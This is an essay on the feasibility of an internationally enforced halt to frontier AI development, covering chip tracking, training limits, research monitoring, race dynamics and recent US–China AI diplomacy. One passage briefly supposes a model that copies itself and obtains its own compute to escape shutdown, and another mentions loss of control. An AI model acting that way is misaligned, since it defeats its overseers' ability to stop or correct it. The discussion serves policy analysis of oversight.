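The electricity comparison is a strong objection to halting all AI but a much weaker one to giving up a single capability. How much weaker depends on how much that capability overlaps with useful ones. Filtering out some virology would remove very little of what a developer's customers pay for, but removing hacking ability might also remove much of the model's programming ability, and in that case the comparison would be fairly accurate.

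### What armed forces would keep

Air forces kept supersonic flight when airlines gave it up, and governments would probably keep some AI capabilities that they denied to civilians. The EU's AI Act already exempts military and national security uses. Hacking and codebreaking are useful for spying, and much of the world's most advanced work on both takes place at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, according to VandeHei. The agency also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. When the government asks a company to stop working on codebreaking, it may still intend to continue its own work.

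Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the United States gave them up for its armed forces too, though the Soviet Union secretly kept building them. These weapons are hard to aim and may harm the side that uses them. Both drawbacks are smaller for hacking, and automated AI research could speed up almost any other military programme, so armed forces have much more reason to keep both capabilities.

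Military supersonic flight did little to undermine the civil ban, because airlines couldn't use fighters to carry passengers. Secret software is harder to contain. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA. Within weeks, hackers had built one of them into WannaCry, a program used to lock people's files and demand payment. WannaCry spread to more than 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for it. A government that kept a powerful hacking model for its own use would have to protect it better than the NSA protected those tools.

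## What would a deliberate halt to AI development require?

Supersonic passenger flight ended without a treaty. Congress stopped paying for the Boeing 2707 while Concorde and the Tu-144 were flying, and it could do so safely because nobody else's airliner threatened the United States. A country that halted AI development alone would still be exposed to what others built. A model trained abroad could attack that country's networks or help someone make a virus, and a rival might gain a military advantage. People who want a halt therefore usually propose an international one. They also tend to propose halting the development of general models, because dangerous skills such as hacking come from the same training as useful ones.

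The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely, which might take decades. Since few governments want this now, the paper first calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to halt AI if they decided to.

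History offers no close precedent for a deliberate halt to AI development. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. AI is likely to be extremely useful to businesses and armies well before development would have to stop.

### The machinery

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures a halt might use and grades how ready the technology is. The table shows some of its examples.

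| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments, inspect data centres | Move chips into declared data centres | Chips that prove their own location |
| Control chipmaking | Spot new factories, shut existing ones | Restrict equipment, inspect factories | Check the monitoring hardware in new chips |
| Restrict training and running | Set compute limits, control whole data centres | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring inside chips, monitoring home computers |
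| Keep models from spreading | Limit open releases, vet users | Protect weights from theft | Models that run only on certain hardware |
| Restrict research | Track researchers, train models not to help | Define banned research, monitor researchers' work | None listed |

The grades cover only technical feasibility. Tracking researchers gets the top grade because governments know how to do it, even if voters might not accept it.

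Authorities would first use chipmakers' sales records to trace each shipment to its buyer. Owners would then move their chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could count them. Inspectors might also check where future chips are by timing their replies to a signal. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server sends a signal and gets the chip's reply within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Smuggled chips would be harder to find, and governments might refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

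A simpler plan would pause the production of new AI chips and leave existing ones alone, much like the destruction of Concorde's tooling. Rival states could verify the pause without trusting each other, because chip factories are few, large and hard to hide. Barnett and colleagues suggest it could delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if governments acted soon enough. In 2025 Barnett's team expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold within two years, so the plan weakens every year that factories keep making AI chips.

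To restrict training, governments would ban any training run above a compute threshold and monitor large data centres for violations. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running one, preferably without reading a company's data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could limit the connections between chips or look for signs of training in power use. If rivals didn't trust such methods, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

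Under the plan, people could keep running existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, authorities would also have to watch what models were doing, or check that chips ran only approved models. This oversight would have to cover small clusters as well as large data centres.

A limit on training would not last long without limits on research. Suppose governments left clusters of 100 chips unmonitored. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a cluster could do about 1.3 × 10^24 in a year, roughly one-eightieth of the 10^26 operations in a very large training run. If researchers kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the cluster could match that run after about four years. At 60-fold a year, the fastest estimate, it could do so after about 13 months.

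*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how an international authority could check limits on research as well as on chips. The authority's inspectors might also have to look for work that would undermine verification itself, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers. One possible method is to interview researchers regularly about their work. Peter Barnett thinks there are so few top researchers that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

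States would then have to convince each other that they were complying. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could reveal some hidden data centres without a visit. For the rest, Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That is a useful precedent, but missiles are much easier to count than copied files. An agreement would also need a credible punishment for cheating, which Barnett says might in extreme cases mean military force.

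MIRI combined most of these measures in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but acknowledged that AI progress could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's paper on the closing window tries to persuade even governments that don't want a halt. Its argument has roughly six premises:

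1. Governments may one day decide that AI is dangerous enough to restrain.
2. They would then need to prevent the training of dangerous models, because they probably couldn't control models that already existed.
3. They can prevent training only while they can find the chips, dangerous models need a lot of them, and rival states accept inspections.
4. Current trends are weakening those conditions.
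5. Many of these changes are difficult or impossible to reverse.
6. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

Barnett concludes that governments should take fairly cheap steps now. They should track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report their models' abilities, and begin talks between the United States and China.

A finished model needs only a few chips to run, and even strict surveillance of its developer might not stop copies from spreading. Someone could have copied the weights before the surveillance began, and the developer could extract them from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. A model that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude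 explosions, and notes that even these might fail.

Some of the changes that would make a halt harder could be undone. States that refuse inspections can change their minds, and AI companies can lose political influence. It would be difficult to locate untracked chips or reduce the public's dependence on AI. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo the discovery of better training methods or the creation of a dangerous model.

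### Where the argument is weakest

What a halt would require depends largely on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. The plan assumes that existing models don't qualify. But in November 2026, about three months after the paper, Moonshot published the weights of a model that hacked about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that ability is catastrophic, the window has already closed for hacking. If it isn't, governments need a way to recognise a model that is catastrophic, and Barnett accepts that current tests can't do this reliably. It may be better to think of a separate window for each capability.

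The claim that governments couldn't control existing models is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants a model's advice on a biological weapon needs to run only one copy. Automated AI research, or a hacking campaign against thousands of companies, might need many copies running for weeks. In that case, governments that could no longer control the weights could still limit the damage by monitoring large clusters. Barnett allows for this where a model becomes dangerous only after using a lot of compute.

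Some of the recommended steps have drawbacks. Barnett wants better relations with China, but also export controls to keep chipmaking in few hands. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators broadly agree that tighter controls will push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If those companies succeed, the controls will have helped create a second supply chain. That might still take many years, and relaxing the controls would put more advanced chips in places that inspectors may never see.

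Not being able to identify a point of no return is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally every year. A government can't use it to decide how much to give up, so it is a much better argument for chip tracking than for an immediate halt.

### Rivalry

The United States safely left the race to build a supersonic airliner, despite Najeeb Halaby's warnings. Whether a country could leave an AI race as safely depends on what the winner would gain and how dangerous the race itself would be.

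Suppose two equally matched countries each choose whether to race to develop AI. The winner gains 100 points and the loser loses 100. If only one country races, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 10 per cent chance and hurts both. If both race, they take less care and the chance of disaster rises to 15 per cent. If neither races, both score zero. The table shows a country's average score for three possible levels of harm from a disaster.

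| Cost of a disaster to each country | Rival holds back: race or hold back | Rival races: race or hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +40 or 0 | −75 or −140 | Race |
| 1,000 | −10 or 0 | −150 or −190 | Do what the rival does |
| 2,000 | −110 or 0 | −300 or −290 | Hold back |

For example, a country that races alone when a disaster costs 500 can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

In an example with invented figures, if a disaster means losing 500 points, both countries race and lose 75 points on average, although both would do better if both held back. A treaty would then have to punish cheating. If the loss is 1,000 points, each country wants to hold back if it is sure the other will, so good inspections might be enough. If the loss is 2,000, neither country needs a treaty. The same technology might therefore call for very different agreements, depending on how bad a disaster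 would be.

Leaders would act on their own estimates of AI's benefits and dangers. If they overestimated the benefits, they could race for something worth no more than a fleet of supersonic airliners. Heninger has pointed out that officials don't know AI will bring the promised wealth, only that someone is telling them it will. Prestige can also keep a race going, as it did with Concorde. Leaders can underestimate the danger too, and they would then race when holding back was in their own interest.

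Aguirre thinks governments have misjudged what they would gain from highly autonomous, superhuman AI, because it would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it. Barnett and Scher make a similar case against an American government project to build such systems first. The project would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid war, keep its AI under control and resist using it to seize power. Even with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of meeting all five. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and locking in a harmful regime as high on this path. These ratings are judgements by people who already favour a halt, and supporters of the project could reply that losing the race to a dictatorship would be worse.

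States might also stop each other by force. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have each country threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance. Barnett and Scher doubt this would be stable, because security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for rival governments to see and attack it in time.

Technology races are probably more dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Hatz describes a modelling study that found this, and also found that spending on safety could increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

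The United States could still stop first. Barnett and Scher expect that an American halt would not last if other countries carried on, but they think it could allow time for negotiations and show that Washington took the danger seriously. The amount of time would depend on the size of the American lead. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. Negotiators would probably need longer than that to agree on inspections.

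Whether countries agreed to a halt would also depend on its terms. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. According to a study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A halt that froze AI at its present level would leave the United States ahead, so China might object as the Soviet Union did.

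### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt. In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China announced that the two countries would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

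After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

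On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States would not allow anything meant to "control and stifle" AI, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). That report says he opposed "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Either position would rule out the kind of treaty MIRI wants.

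Xi called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also described AI as an engine of growth and urged the region to use more of it, so his call for cooperation on safety is far from an agreement to halt development.

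Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts one use of AI but leaves both countries free to build more capable models. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be difficult to check because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

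Bessent also said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Days before the summit, the US government had moved to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Such controls give officials practice in tracking chips, which a halt would require, but for now the US is using them to compete with China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

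### Would a halt need a police state?

Critics had already objected in 2023 that a long halt would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, feared that enforcing a ban would require a global government, which could become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. He argued that research could move to countries with looser rules, and that better methods might eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a home computer. He would have accepted a police state to prevent a clearly imminent catastrophe, but did not think the evidence showed one.

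The blogger Scott Alexander worried more about what people would lose from a halt. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50 per cent chance that dangers such as engineered pandemics and economic stagnation would lead to death or severe decline within a century.

Heninger replied later that year that ordinary regulation had stopped industries before without a police state. No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators made reactors too expensive to build. The rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned of this gap in advance, in 1978, might have expected a war or a dictatorship to cause it.

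Heninger also doubted that research would simply move abroad. An industry's inventors tend to gather in a few cities with money and skilled workers, and other countries can't easily recreate those conditions. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. He accepted that countries can copy a finished technology much more easily than invent one, which supports Peter Barnett's case for acting before a dangerous model exists.

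Nuclear power is only partly comparable to AI. American regulators could stop new reactors at home regardless of whether France built them, but a halt meant to prevent a global catastrophe would have to cover every country able to cause one. The hardware needed for dangerous AI might also shrink enough to fit under a desk, which a reactor can't do.

How fast training methods improved during a halt would largely determine whether it could rely on ordinary regulation. Heninger expected progress to slow sharply as money and talent moved to other industries. If he is right, a ban might hold for decades by controlling a few chipmakers and data centres. If small groups could keep improving training methods at near the present rate, inspectors would soon need to check much smaller computers, as Matthew Barnett feared. Nobody has tested this, because the leading developers have never stopped.

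Matthew Barnett and Heninger disagree less about shorter halts. Barnett thought ordinary regulation might sustain a pause of 50 years, though not one of 1,000. Heninger's evidence comes mostly from pauses of about 50 years. He thought that a much longer pause would require each generation to persuade the next that the rules were worth keeping, and that a police state would face the same problem.

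Alexander's figures also don't count against a short pause. If a 50 per cent danger were spread evenly over a century, about 7 per cent of it would fall in the first ten years (1 − 0.5^0.1). A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below 13 per cent, even if AI would have removed all the other dangers at once. Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. Heninger thought the 50 per cent figure was far too high.

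MIRI's plans have since given both sides better evidence. Critics can now point to proposals to monitor researchers' computers and limit sales of powerful home computers, though MIRI's authors hope to exempt consumers unless dangerous models have spread or training has become very cheap. Barnett and colleagues concede that the measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful, lasting regime as medium even under the halt they favour.

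Supporters of a treaty argue that the alternatives are more intrusive. Governments that wait until dangerous models exist would have to monitor far more computers, and a country that won the race could impose its will on everyone else. They would rather have a treaty with the same obligations for every member. This is a good argument for inspecting large data centres early, while few people would notice the inspections. It is weaker 20 years later, when better AI methods might mean the same treaty has to cover much smaller machines.

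The cost of stopping has also grown since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $150 billion a year, and Peter Barnett expects a society that depends on AI to resist restraint more strongly. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so its immediate cost would be much smaller than that revenue suggests. People would mainly give up the improvements they expected next, and investors have already committed trillions of dollars on the assumption that those improvements will come.
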